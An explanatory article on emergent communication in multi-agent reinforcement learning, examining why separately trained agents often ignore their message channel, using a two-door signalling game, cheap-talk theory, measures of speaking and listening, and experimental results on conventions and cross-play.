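# The Grounding Problem in Emergent Communication: Why Reinforcement-Learning Agents Often Ignore Their Channel

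## What are the agents given, and what do they have to learn?

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how artificial agents with no common language develop one. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, uses the term for communication that develops through the agents' interaction without being programmed in advance. The field's template is a signalling game by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. Research grew quickly between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

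Agents in this research are given a channel, which carries messages from one agent to another. They have to learn a code, which consists of the speaker's mapping from what it knows to messages and the listener's way of acting on those messages. They could in principle invent one, but agents that learn separately often ignore the channel. A common explanation is that the messages lack grounding, meaning that nothing ties them to anything in the world, so a listener has no way to learn what they stand for. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) calls this lack of grounding the main challenge for agents that learn to communicate without central help.

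### A game with two doors

A small game is enough to illustrate the problem. A prize lies behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door with probability 0.4. The speaker sees where the prize is but can only send the letter "a" or "b". The listener cannot see the prize. It receives the letter and opens one door. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise. Then a new round begins, with the prize hidden again at the same odds.

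In reinforcement learning, a round is called an episode, and the 1 or 0 at the end is the reward. Each agent has only a partial observation of the situation, because the speaker observes the prize and the listener observes the letter. An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. The agents begin with more or less random policies and adjust them over many episodes. In bigger tasks, an episode runs for many time steps (the number of steps is the horizon), and the policy depends on a history of what the agent has observed and done so far.

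An ordinary multi-agent task becomes a communication task when each agent also chooses a message to send. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) has each agent pick both an environment action and a communication action at every step. The environment action changes the world, while the communication action is observed by other agents but has no direct effect on the world or the reward. The paper adds that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each has a partial view. A lone agent has nobody to inform, and an agent that already sees everything learns nothing from others' messages about the world.

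Formally, the agents have to find policies π₁, …, πₙ that maximise

J(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],  t = 0, …, H − 1,  where each agent i draws (aᵢ, mᵢ) from πᵢ( · | hᵢ).

Here s is the true state of the world (in the example, where the prize is) and a is the list of all the agents' ordinary actions. Agent i's message is mᵢ, and hᵢ is its history, including the messages it has received. R is the reward, which is the same for every agent. H is the horizon, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance. The messages m do not appear in R and do not affect the next state, so a message can change the reward only by entering another agent's history and changing what that agent does.

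Without the messages, this setup is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of cooperative learning in Amato's (2024) textbook, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A modeller can add messages to the lists of actions and observations without any new theory. Amato also cites an older result from planning showing that if communication is instant, free and noiseless, sharing all observations at every step is optimal. That result assumes that receivers can interpret the messages, which agents without a code cannot do.

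### Sixteen pairs of policies

Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is very hard in general, even for someone who knows all the rules, because the number of candidate policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. The two-door game is small enough to avoid this difficulty. The speaker and the listener each have four deterministic policies, so the average rewards of all 16 pairs fit in a small table.

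| Speaker | Listener: "a" → left, "b" → right | Listener: "a" → right, "b" → left | Listener: always left | Listener: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize left → "a", right → "b" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prize left → "b", right → "a" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always "a" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always "b" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A listener that ignores the letters does best by always opening the left door, which earns 0.6. A working code earns 1.0, so the channel is worth 0.4 per episode. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reasons similarly that a receiver that learns nothing from the signal can do no better than the act that suits the most probable state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses nearly the same game with two equally likely states, where guessing earns 0.5 and a code earns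 1. The uneven odds here give the listener a default that is better than a coin toss, as most realistic tasks do.

The two cells with 1.0 are opposite codes, with "a" meaning left in one and right in the other. The rewards favour neither. Skyrms points out that, for any number of states, signals have no intrinsic meaning and any reshuffling of the signals in a perfect code gives another perfect code. With three states and three signals, there are six perfect codes.

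The two codes are equally good, but the agents must settle on the same one. If the speaker uses the first code and the listener uses the second, the listener opens the wrong door every time and they earn 0, less than the 0.6 they could earn without a channel. Because more than one code can work, Garrido-Merchán expects separate training runs to produce incompatible codes, even when each run succeeds.

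Each agent has only its own observations, its own choices and a stream of ones and zeros. Neither has the table, which would let a person pick one of the two good cells and tell both agents to use it.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have studied messages of this kind for decades under the name cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) describes it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. All three hold in the two-door game. Sending a letter doesn't reduce the speaker's reward or commit it to anything, and the listener cannot check the letter before opening a door.

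Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such talk does not affect pay-offs directly but does affect them if people respond to it. They reject both the view that talk cannot matter and the view that it reliably leads to efficient outcomes. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and both she and the employer want her in the job that fits. She can just tell the employer, and the employer can believe her. She could equally say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the employer understands her.

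The usual worry about cheap talk is lying, and theory gives exact limits on how much a speaker with a motive to mislead can communicate. Garrido-Merchán works through a classic model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. If the speaker wants an exaggeration of 0.05, a stable code can distinguish at most three ranges of the number. At 0.25 or more, no informative code is stable. But in the two-door game the two agents always get the same reward, so the speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener and the listener has no reason to be suspicious. Conflict of interest therefore cannot explain silence in this game, though it can in others.

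### Learning from a reward

Most of the research on this subject uses one of two families of learning rules, and both are simple in outline.

A policy-gradient learner stores its policy as a set of adjustable numbers ψ, usually the weights of a neural network. After an episode it makes the actions it took more likely if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Leaving out the discount, the basic update is

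ψ ← ψ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | h).

G is the reward that followed the action, b is a baseline (roughly, what the agent expected), and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which to move ψ to make the action more likely. Suppose the speaker sees the prize on the left, sends "a" half the time in that situation, and expects a reward of 0.5. With a step size of 1 and the simplest kind of policy, the update after sending "a" raises the probability of "a" from 0.50 to about 0.56 if the agent was rewarded, and lowers it to about 0.44 if it got nothing.

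Q-learning works with values instead. The agent keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the reward it can expect from each action in each situation. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then takes a random one, to keep exploring. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ].

The term with max is the value of the best action at the next step. In the two-door game each agent makes only one choice per episode, so that term drops out and the estimate moves part of the way towards the latest reward. If α is 0.1 and the speaker's estimate for "a" is 0.5, a success raises it to 0.55 and a failure lowers it to 0.45.

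Under either rule, a message is one more action, and the agent judges it by the reward that follows. But as Foerster and colleagues explain, a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the update discourages the sender from using it again, even if the message was sensible.

The agents are also not guaranteed to learn a good joint policy. According to Amato, policy-gradient learners that update at the same time on the same episodes will, under mild assumptions, reach a local optimum, which is a joint policy that no small change improves. A local optimum can be far from the best policy. Separate Q-learners lack even that guarantee, and Amato knows of no multi-agent method that is certain to find the global optimum when agents have partial views.

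### What passes between the agents during training

So far each agent has learned alone. Many published systems relax this, and whether a code appears depends heavily on how they do it.

Under decentralised training, each agent updates its own policy using only its observations, its actions and the shared reward. It has no access to the other agent's internals. For the listener, the speaker is therefore part of the environment, and this environment keeps changing because the speaker is learning too. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For example, opening the left door after an "a" may earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, although the rules of the game are the same. Amato notes that decentralised training is the only option when agents must learn as they operate, with no joint training phase beforehand. Lin and colleagues prefer it because it most closely matches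 how animals and humans came to communicate, with no supervisor or central coordinator.

Parameter sharing uses one network for all the agents. Each agent runs its own copy, with its own observations and usually a number that identifies it, but all the agents' experience trains the same weights. Amato counts this as centralised training, since agents that learn separately out in the world could not do it. Independent PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, normally shares parameters despite its name, so results for "independent" agents do not always come from agents that learned separately.

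A third arrangement adds a centralised critic. A critic is a learned estimate of future reward, which the learning rule uses to judge actions. A centralised critic bases this estimate on the observations and actions of all the agents. It is used only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own history. This is one version of centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) describes as the most common approach in the field. Amato is sceptical that a centralised critic helps much. Under mild assumptions, centralised and decentralised critics are the same in theory, and in practice they often perform alike, with the centralised one sometimes worse. In its usual form, a centralised critic gives the speaker only a better-informed score for the message it sent.

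A differentiable channel gives the agents more. During training, the speaker's message is a real number that feeds straight into the listener's network, and the training procedure passes the listener's error back through the message to adjust the speaker. The speaker therefore gets a correction to the message itself, whereas in the other arrangements it finds out only whether things went well. Foerster and colleagues built one system without this correction between agents, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), and one with it, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning). After training, DIAL agents send ordinary discrete messages. A code that arises this way is real, but it is little evidence of what two separate learners could have found, because the two networks were in effect one during training.

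Separate learners are therefore the hard case, and the two-door game shows why their failure is puzzling. Successful communication would raise both agents' reward from 0.6 to 1.0, sending messages carries no penalty, and neither agent would gain by deceiving the other. Yet separate learners often fail to communicate, and in tasks of this kind they can finish training with a speaker whose letters mean nothing and a listener that always opens the left door.

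## How can one tell whether agents use their channel, and how often do they not?

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, measure speaking and listening separately, because reading the messages is not enough to tell whether agents communicate. A speaker's messages may match its observations perfectly while the listener ignores them, and a team may do well for reasons unrelated to its messages.

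### Speaking and listening

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently from how it would behave with an empty message, which in practice is a string of zeros. The condition for positive listening is

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0 for some message m,

where π(o, m) is the agent's policy when it observes o and receives m. The bars measure how far apart the two resulting courses of action are likely to be. Lowe and colleagues admit that both definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel meet them to some degree, so the useful question is how strongly an agent signals or listens.

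In the two-door game, signalling and listening can each occur without the other. Suppose the speaker sends "a" when the prize is on the left and "b" when it is on the right, but the listener always opens the left door. The speaker signals perfectly, the listener ignores the signal, and the agents earn 0.6. Now suppose the speaker picks its letter by tossing a coin, while the listener opens the left door on "a" and the right door on "b". The listener depends entirely on letters that carry no information, and the average reward falls to 0.5. Even when the speaker signals and the listener listens, they can fail because they may use opposite codes.

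### The main tests

The most common test is whether having a channel raises the reward. Lowe and colleagues accept a gain as sufficient evidence of both signalling and listening, but they do not take the lack of a gain as proof that agents are not communicating. A team without a channel may reach the same reward by settling on a convention.

They also warn that researchers should compare a team trained with a channel to one trained without. Many researchers instead cut a trained team's channel. A neural network can fail when its inputs differ from its training inputs, so replacing the messages with zeros may cause mistakes even if the messages meant nothing.

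Speaker consistency measures signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of actions and messages, and p is how often each occurs. The speaker in the two-door game only sends a letter, but the same formula works with its observation in place of the action. With natural logarithms, a perfect speaker scores 0.67, the maximum possible when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. It gets this score whether the listener follows the letters or always opens the left door.

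One remedy is to apply the formula to one agent's message and the other agent's action, but this measure, called instantaneous coordination, can miss real listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that truthfully announces its next action to a partner, who picks the best reply. If the payoffs change at random every round, the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Over many rounds, every reply follows every announcement equally often, so the measure is zero even though the partner uses each announcement.

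Causal influence of communication avoids this problem by intervening on the message. The researcher stops the game just before the listener acts, feeds the listener each possible message in turn while keeping its observation fixed, and records the probability of each action. The researcher uses the mutual-information formula to turn these probabilities into a score for that game, then averages the scores over many games. In the two-door game, with both letters equally likely, a listener that follows the letters scores 0.69 and one that always opens the left door scores 0.

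This score can be too low for two reasons. The algorithm printed in the paper weights each message by the probability that the speaker sends it in that situation. A speaker with a perfect code always sends the same message for a given observation, so there is nothing to compare, and the score is 0 even if the listener acts on what it receives. Weighting all messages equally fixes this. The one-step version also measures only the listener's next action, so it misses later responses in longer tasks.

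Scrambling replaces each message with a random one before it reaches the listener. If researchers do this throughout training, any pattern in the speaker's messages must have some cause other than the listener's response. A less disruptive variant swaps in a real message from a different episode, which looks normal but has the wrong content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applies such swaps to pairs of language-model agents that pass each other internal representations instead of text.

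Their results show that the reward test can mislead. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the channel lowered one small model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point. Messages about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. On harder problems, the channel raised accuracy by 15.00 points, but messages about another problem still raised it by 8.33. A gain in reward is therefore weaker evidence than Lowe and colleagues suggest, at least for language models, because receiving any message can change how well the receiver performs.

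### Messages that predict an action and change almost nothing

Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on matrix games, in which two agents choose actions at the same time and a table gives the reward for every combination. Before acting, one agent sent a symbol, and the other saw it and replied with one. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with vocabularies of 4, 6 and 10 symbols. The agents had partly shared and partly conflicting interests, and each could see both agents' payoffs. They learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

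The agents never learned to communicate when the payoffs stayed the same in every round. When the researchers drew new payoffs each round, a code seemed to appear, although further tests suggested otherwise. In the smallest games, speaker consistency rose to about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and plots of the policies showed one agent clearly announcing its next action.

| Measure | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
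|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Speaker consistency, untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Speaker consistency, separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |
| Average causal influence | 1.408 | 1.797 | 2.303 |
| Lowest possible causal influence | 1.386 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
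| Games within 2% of the lowest possible value | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Messages predicted the sender's action about equally well when scrambling kept them from reaching the other agent. Scrambling also barely changed the reward, which in the smallest games was 1.42 with scrambling and 1.43 without it. So the agents had not developed their apparent code to inform each other.

The cause was that each agent used the same inner layers to choose its action and its message. To choose good actions, those layers had to group situations by the action they called for, and the message was computed from the same layers. Even a message output with random, untrained weights will then tend to send different symbols before different actions. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, speaker consistency nearly disappeared, although some remained in the four-action games.

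The influence scores are easy to misread because their minimum is not zero. A listener whose behaviour never changes scores 1.386, 1.792 or 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of the vocabulary sizes 4, 6 and 10. The printed algorithm would give that listener 0, so the reported scores seem to include the logarithm as an added constant. A reader who assumed a minimum of zero would conclude that the eight-action games show the most influence, because they have the highest score, when they actually show the least.

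Subtracting the floor leaves an average of 0.022 in the two-action games. A listener with two equally likely messages would score about that much if it chose a given action with probability 0.6 after one message and 0.4 after the other. Agents in the smallest games therefore listened, but only weakly.

The agents also had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action, and leaving out its message hardly reduced their accuracy, because most of what the message could add was already clear from the payoffs. They repeated the experiment with agents that remembered the previous five rounds and again found consistent messages that survived scrambling. These results are good evidence that signalling can be an accidental result of design, but much weaker evidence that agents fail to find a code they need.

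### A listener that heads for the middle

In an earlier experiment, the listener did need the speaker's message. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, placed a speaker and a listener in a flat world with three landmarks of different colours. The speaker sees the target's colour and can send a symbol at every step. The listener sees the landmarks and can move, but does not know which one is the target. Both agents earn more reward the closer the listener gets to the target.

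The researchers trained agents for 25,000 episodes with several standard methods, each agent learning independently. DDPG, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, did best, with its listener reaching the target in 32.0% of test episodes. Deep Q-learning reached 24.8%, TRPO 20.6%, a basic actor-critic method 17.2% and REINFORCE 13.6%. A listener choosing among the three landmarks at random would succeed about a third of the time, so none of these methods did better than guessing. MADDPG, a version of DDPG with a centralised critic, reached the target in 84.0% of episodes.

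According to the paper, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks, while the DDPG speaker kept repeating the same symbol. Going to the middle is a sensible default when the reward depends on distance and the message is no help. But the REINFORCE listener had probably not learned even this default. It ended up 3.333 from the target on average, compared with 0.456 for the DDPG listener, and a listener standing in the middle would be about equally far from the target under either method.

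The success rates also give the share of episodes that succeeded, not the share of training runs in which the agents learned to communicate. A listener that heads for the middle sometimes reaches the right landmark by luck, and one that uses the speaker's symbols correctly sometimes stays just outside the target area. The researchers also did not measure causal influence. If a speaker never changes its symbol, an observer cannot tell whether the listener would have reacted to a different one.

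Separate learners did succeed at some of the paper's communication tasks. Policy-gradient agents succeeded when the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step, and also when the agents and landmarks always started in the same evenly spaced positions. In another task, a receiver had to reconstruct one of two possible secrets while an eavesdropper listened. Separately trained DDPG agents conveyed the secret in 92.7% of cases against an eavesdropper trained the same way, but in only 65.3% against one trained with MADDPG.

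Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, later gave separate learners a better chance at the landmark task. They tuned each method on this task and trained the policy-gradient methods for 20 million steps, or 800,000 episodes, 32 times as many as in 2017. Scores are negative because the listener's distance from the target is counted as a penalty and summed. The paper describes a score of around −17 as an inferior solution where learning can get stuck.

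Without parameter sharing, independent Q-learning scored −18.6 at its best point in training, independent actor-critic −17.1 and independent PPO −15.6. QMIX, which trains the agents' value estimates jointly, scored −11.6. Parameter sharing improved actor-critic to −12.6 and PPO to −13.1, but hardly helped Q-learning. The results for separate learners varied widely between the five runs (±4.4 for PPO). This could mean that the agents learned a code in some runs and not in others, although averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

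### Why an unused channel is not always a failure

Some channels go unused because the messages are redundant, as in the matrix games. The same method can produce useful messages in one task and redundant ones in another. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents jointly control simulated walking robots. Acting without messages did not lower their reward on one version of the Ant robot, but cut it from 2527 to 982 on the HalfCheetah robot. The agents still had messages while learning a model of their world, so the experiment does not show how a team trained entirely without messages would perform.

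A cleaner check for redundancy is to give the listener the speaker's information directly. If the listener then does no better than it does without a channel, the speaker has nothing useful to tell it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar check in a hunting game where at least two predators must be next to their prey to catch it. Predators that could see one another did much better than those that could not. Giving the second group a channel closed part of the gap, so the messages were useful and the agents used them. But these agents shared parameters, and the whole system was trained end to end.

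In other tasks, agents fail to find a code even though messages would help. The landmark task is the clearest example, because MADDPG agents succeed at it with the same channel. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) tested a two-way version in which each agent knows only its partner's target. After 240,000 episodes, independent learners had settled at lower scores than methods with centralised training, except for a Q-learner with a memory of earlier steps, which caught up with the centralised methods. All the independent learners shared parameters, so this is a milder test than fully separate training. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) also describes communication as hard to learn without centralised training.

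A failure to communicate means less when the speaker has nothing to gain from communicating. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested fully separate agents on a choice between left and right in which only one agent knew the correct answer. Each agent got 1 for choosing correctly and lost 0.1 otherwise, so the informed agent could collect its full reward without helping its partner. Agents that learned messages as ordinary actions did no better as a group than agents without a channel. When the researchers changed the rules so that both agents got 1 only if both chose correctly, the agents learned to communicate, but they learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward than agents with a separate training goal for messages.

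Some experiments may stop too early. The reward may stay flat for a long time before a code forms, and during that time a run that is about to improve looks the same as one that never will. Stopping too early probably does not explain the whole failure in the landmark task, however. In the results of Papoudakis and colleagues, separate actor-critic learners still scored about −17 after 32 times as many episodes. These results do not rule out a later improvement in any particular run.

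### What the record says about frequency

Even recent studies often measure listening in ways that leave room for doubt. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it as the reward gained when communication is on. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) reports that replacing every message with 0 lowered a trained team's success rate from 89.4% to 88.6%, and concludes that the agents actively used their messages. A drop of less than one percentage point is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the agents could have made some mistakes because the zeroed messages were unfamiliar.

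The effect is far larger in *Latent Telepathy* (2026), where robots send each other representations of what they perceive. The researchers froze the trained policies and corrupted the messages in several ways, including swapping in real messages from other environments. Every kind of corruption roughly halved performance, which is strong evidence that the robots relied on the messages' content.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Did agents use the channel? |
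|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues, 2017 | Separate DDPG learners against a centralised critic | Target reached in 32.0% against 84.0% of episodes | Separate learners apparently did not |
| Lowe and colleagues, 2019 | Changing the message in matrix games | Influence near its floor in 89.3% to 99.9% of games | Hardly, but messages were redundant |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | Separate PPO learners against QMIX | Score of −15.6 against −11.6 | Perhaps in some runs |
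| Lee and colleagues | Independent learners against centralised training | Lower scores, except with memory | Not tested directly |
| Li and colleagues | Discrete messages against no channel | Large gain | Yes, with shared parameters |
| Yoshida and Taniguchi | Messages as actions against no channel | No gain with individual rewards, clear gain with a joint reward | Only with a joint reward |
| *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* | Messages set to 0, with agents seeing only part of the world | Success fell from 31.89% to 30.26% | Little, if at all |
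| *Latent Telepathy* | Corrupted messages | Score fell from 1.000 to between 0.41 and 0.56 | Yes |
| *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* | Acting without messages | No loss on one robot, large loss on another | Depends on the task |

These results can't be combined into an overall failure rate because the studies use different tasks, training methods and tests. Peters and colleagues find that comparing results remains a problem throughout the field. The most relevant agents are those that learn separately and share a reward, but none of the studies of such agents in the table measures causal influence. The evidence that these agents ignore their channel is therefore less direct than it looks, and comes mainly from low scores and researchers' observations of the agents' behavior.

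## What would give a message its meaning?

In the two-door game, the letter "a" could stand for left or right, and nothing about the letter itself favours either. Researchers call such a message ungrounded, but they use "grounding" both for a link between a message and something in the world and for agreement between agents on what that link is. A speaker can link "a" to the left door without the listener sharing that link.

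### A link to the world

The idea of a link goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the question of how an artificial system's symbols could have meaning regardless of how people interpret them. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. In a passage quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he asks how meaning could be more than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His answer, summarised in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), is that a system that can tell its perceptual inputs apart and sort them into categories can attach a few elementary symbols to those categories. It can then combine these symbols to build the rest of its language.

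The speaker in the two-door game can easily meet this standard because it observes the prize. If it always sends "a" for left and "b" for right, its letters are reliably linked to the world. This link can be entirely private. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. A notebook in homemade shorthand is an everyday example.

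The listener is more like the reader of the Chinese dictionary. It observes "a" but not the prize, so it has nothing to connect the letter to until it opens a door and receives a reward.

### An agreement about the link

The standard philosophical account of such agreement comes from Lewis's *Convention* (1969). It starts from coordination problems, in which people have to match their choices and could do so in more than one way, as when drivers can all keep left or all keep right. A convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis requires that everyone follows the regularity and expects the others to. He also requires that everyone would rather follow some alternative if the others did, which makes a convention arbitrary.

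Lewis treats signals as a special case of convention. In his example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere how the British are coming. In the familiar version, one lantern means by land and two mean by sea. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, set out the pay-offs in a table. Both men get 1 if they use the same code, whichever it is, and 0 if they use opposite codes. On this account, a signal's meaning is just the two men's expectations about when to use it and how to respond. Lepore and Stone point out that this makes meaning rather coarse. One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "defend the land route", just as "a" could mean "the prize is on the left" or "open the left door".

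Two trained networks need not have expectations about each other, so their code may not strictly be a convention in Lewis's sense. Lepore and Stone say much the same about honeybees, which signal the location of nectar by dancing but probably do not reason about other bees. In all these cases, however, once both sides use a code, neither can do better by changing its part alone.

### Why no code is better than another

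The two opposite codes in the two-door game are an instance of a general symmetry. Suppose there are K states and K messages. The speaker sends f(s) in state s, and the listener responds to message m with the act g(m). Now reshuffle the messages by any rule σ, and let the listener undo the reshuffling before it acts. In state s it does

g(σ⁻¹(σ(f(s)))) = g(f(s)),

which is what it did before. Every state leads to the same act, so the reward is the same. There are K! ways to reshuffle K messages (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so any perfect code belongs to a family of K! equally good ones. The number grows quickly, from 6 for three messages to 3,628,800 for ten.

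Suppose the game has a third door and the prize is equally likely to be behind each. The speaker and listener choose their codes separately. The speaker sends "a" for left, "b" for middle and "c" for right, while the listener uses one of the six possible codes.

| How the listener reads "a", "b", "c" | Prizes found |
|---|---|
| Left, middle, right | 3 out of 3 |
| Left, right, middle | 1 out of 3 |
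| Right, middle, left | 1 out of 3 |
| Middle, left, right | 1 out of 3 |
| Middle, right, left | 0 out of 3 |
| Right, left, middle | 0 out of 3 |

The average is 1 out of 3, no better than guessing. For any K, two agents that pick their codes independently at random will succeed on average in 1/K of the states. In the original game, that means a reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 they could earn by ignoring the channel.

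The uneven odds in that game do not help. They distinguish the left door from the right door, but not "a" from "b". If the listener considers both codes equally likely, then after receiving "a" it should put the probability that the prize is on the left at

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

This is exactly what it would have thought without the letter, so it opens the left door either way.

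### What breaks the symmetry elsewhere

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how much a small difference between options can help strangers coordinate. Two players who have never met each pull a lever, and they score 1 if they choose the same one. When the levers are interchangeable, the players can only pick at random, and they average 0.1. But if a match on one lever scores only 0.9, they can both choose that lever because it is the odd one out. They then score 0.9, compared with an average of about 0.11 if they pick at random among the other nine.

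Lewis makes the same observation about people, who often solve unfamiliar coordination problems by choosing whatever stands out, even if it stands out for being bad. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if they couldn't talk beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

Signals outside the laboratory often have differences of this kind. Lin and colleagues note that animals and people can make only certain sounds, that these sounds carry only a certain distance, and that some resemble natural sounds. Anyone who hears a short-range call can infer that the caller is near, whatever the caller meant. Words that imitate sounds also have a natural connection to what they stand for, although Smith (1998) points out in *Language, conventionality of* that few words are like this.

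A penalty for sending a particular message can also make one of two otherwise equal codes better. If sending "b" in the two-door game reduced the reward by 0.05, using it for the less common right door would give an average reward of 0.98, while using it for the left door would give 0.97. Both codes would still be stable.

People who already share a language have a much stronger guide. The job applicant Sally and her employer both know English, so they have no reason to consider "swordfish".

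Visible actions can work as signals without prior agreement. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a cooking game in which only one of them sees the recipe. The other can watch which ingredients its partner carries to the pot. Carrying an ingredient is part of making the dish, so it is evidence about the recipe even if nobody intends it as a message.

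A free discrete channel has none of these features. A message is just a position in a list, and the speaker can send any message in any situation, with no message penalised more than another. The messages don't resemble anything, have no history and have no direct effect on the world. At the start, only the networks' random initial weights favour one message over another, and these weights differ between agents and between training runs.

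### Meeting a stranger

If chance decides which code a pair learns, agents from different runs should fail to understand each other. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which they pair agents that did not train together. For a speaker and a listener from each of two runs, the cross-play score is

J_XP = ½ [ J(speaker 1, listener 2) + J(speaker 2, listener 1) ],

where J is the average reward. The usual comparison is self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. In the lever game with one odd lever, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary agents earned 1.0 in self-play but failed completely in cross-play.

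Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, ran the test on a communication game between a teacher and a student, with three possible observations and five symbols. At each of the first three steps, both agents see the same observation and the teacher sends a symbol, so it can demonstrate its code. Then only the teacher sees one of the observations. It sends a symbol, and the student has to name what the teacher saw.

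Six agents, each trained with a copy of itself, all learned to play perfectly with that copy. In 30 pairings with unfamiliar partners, their average accuracy was 0.39 (±0.32), close to the one third expected from guessing. The teacher could have taught a new partner its code in the opening steps, but the students had memorised their own codes during training and ignored the demonstration.

Cope and Schoots then changed the channel during training to make memorising useless. Channel permutation randomly reshuffles the symbols once, at the start of each episode. Message mutation randomly replaces some of the teacher's symbols during the demonstration.

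| Training | Accuracy with strangers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary channel | 0.39 |
| Channel permutation, all five symbols | 0.96 |
| Message mutation, probability 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Message mutation, probability 1.0 | 0.49 |

Mutating every symbol worked badly because the teacher never had to learn to choose distinct symbols itself. The mutation experiments also used a different training goal that directly rewarded agents for following the demonstrated code. That goal alone was not enough, since agents trained on it without mutation did poorly with unfamiliar partners.

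The permutation result shows how a link can exist without prior agreement. When Cope and Schoots tested the roles separately, the students could follow any random code that a teacher demonstrated, but the teachers could not adopt another code. The student therefore learned each teacher's private code on the spot, which was possible because both could see what the teacher was naming.

Without that shared view, randomising the channel would not help. If a designer reshuffled the letters in every round of the two-door game, the listener would receive a random letter and could do no better than always opening the left door. Other-play, a training method by Hu and colleagues, has each agent practise with randomly relabelled versions of its partner. Benintendi and colleagues similarly argue that this prevents arbitrary conventions but may leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. Their own agents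 also see where their partner is attending. In a game where two players must pick the same card out of five, these agents did better with partners they had not trained with than agents trained with other-play alone did.

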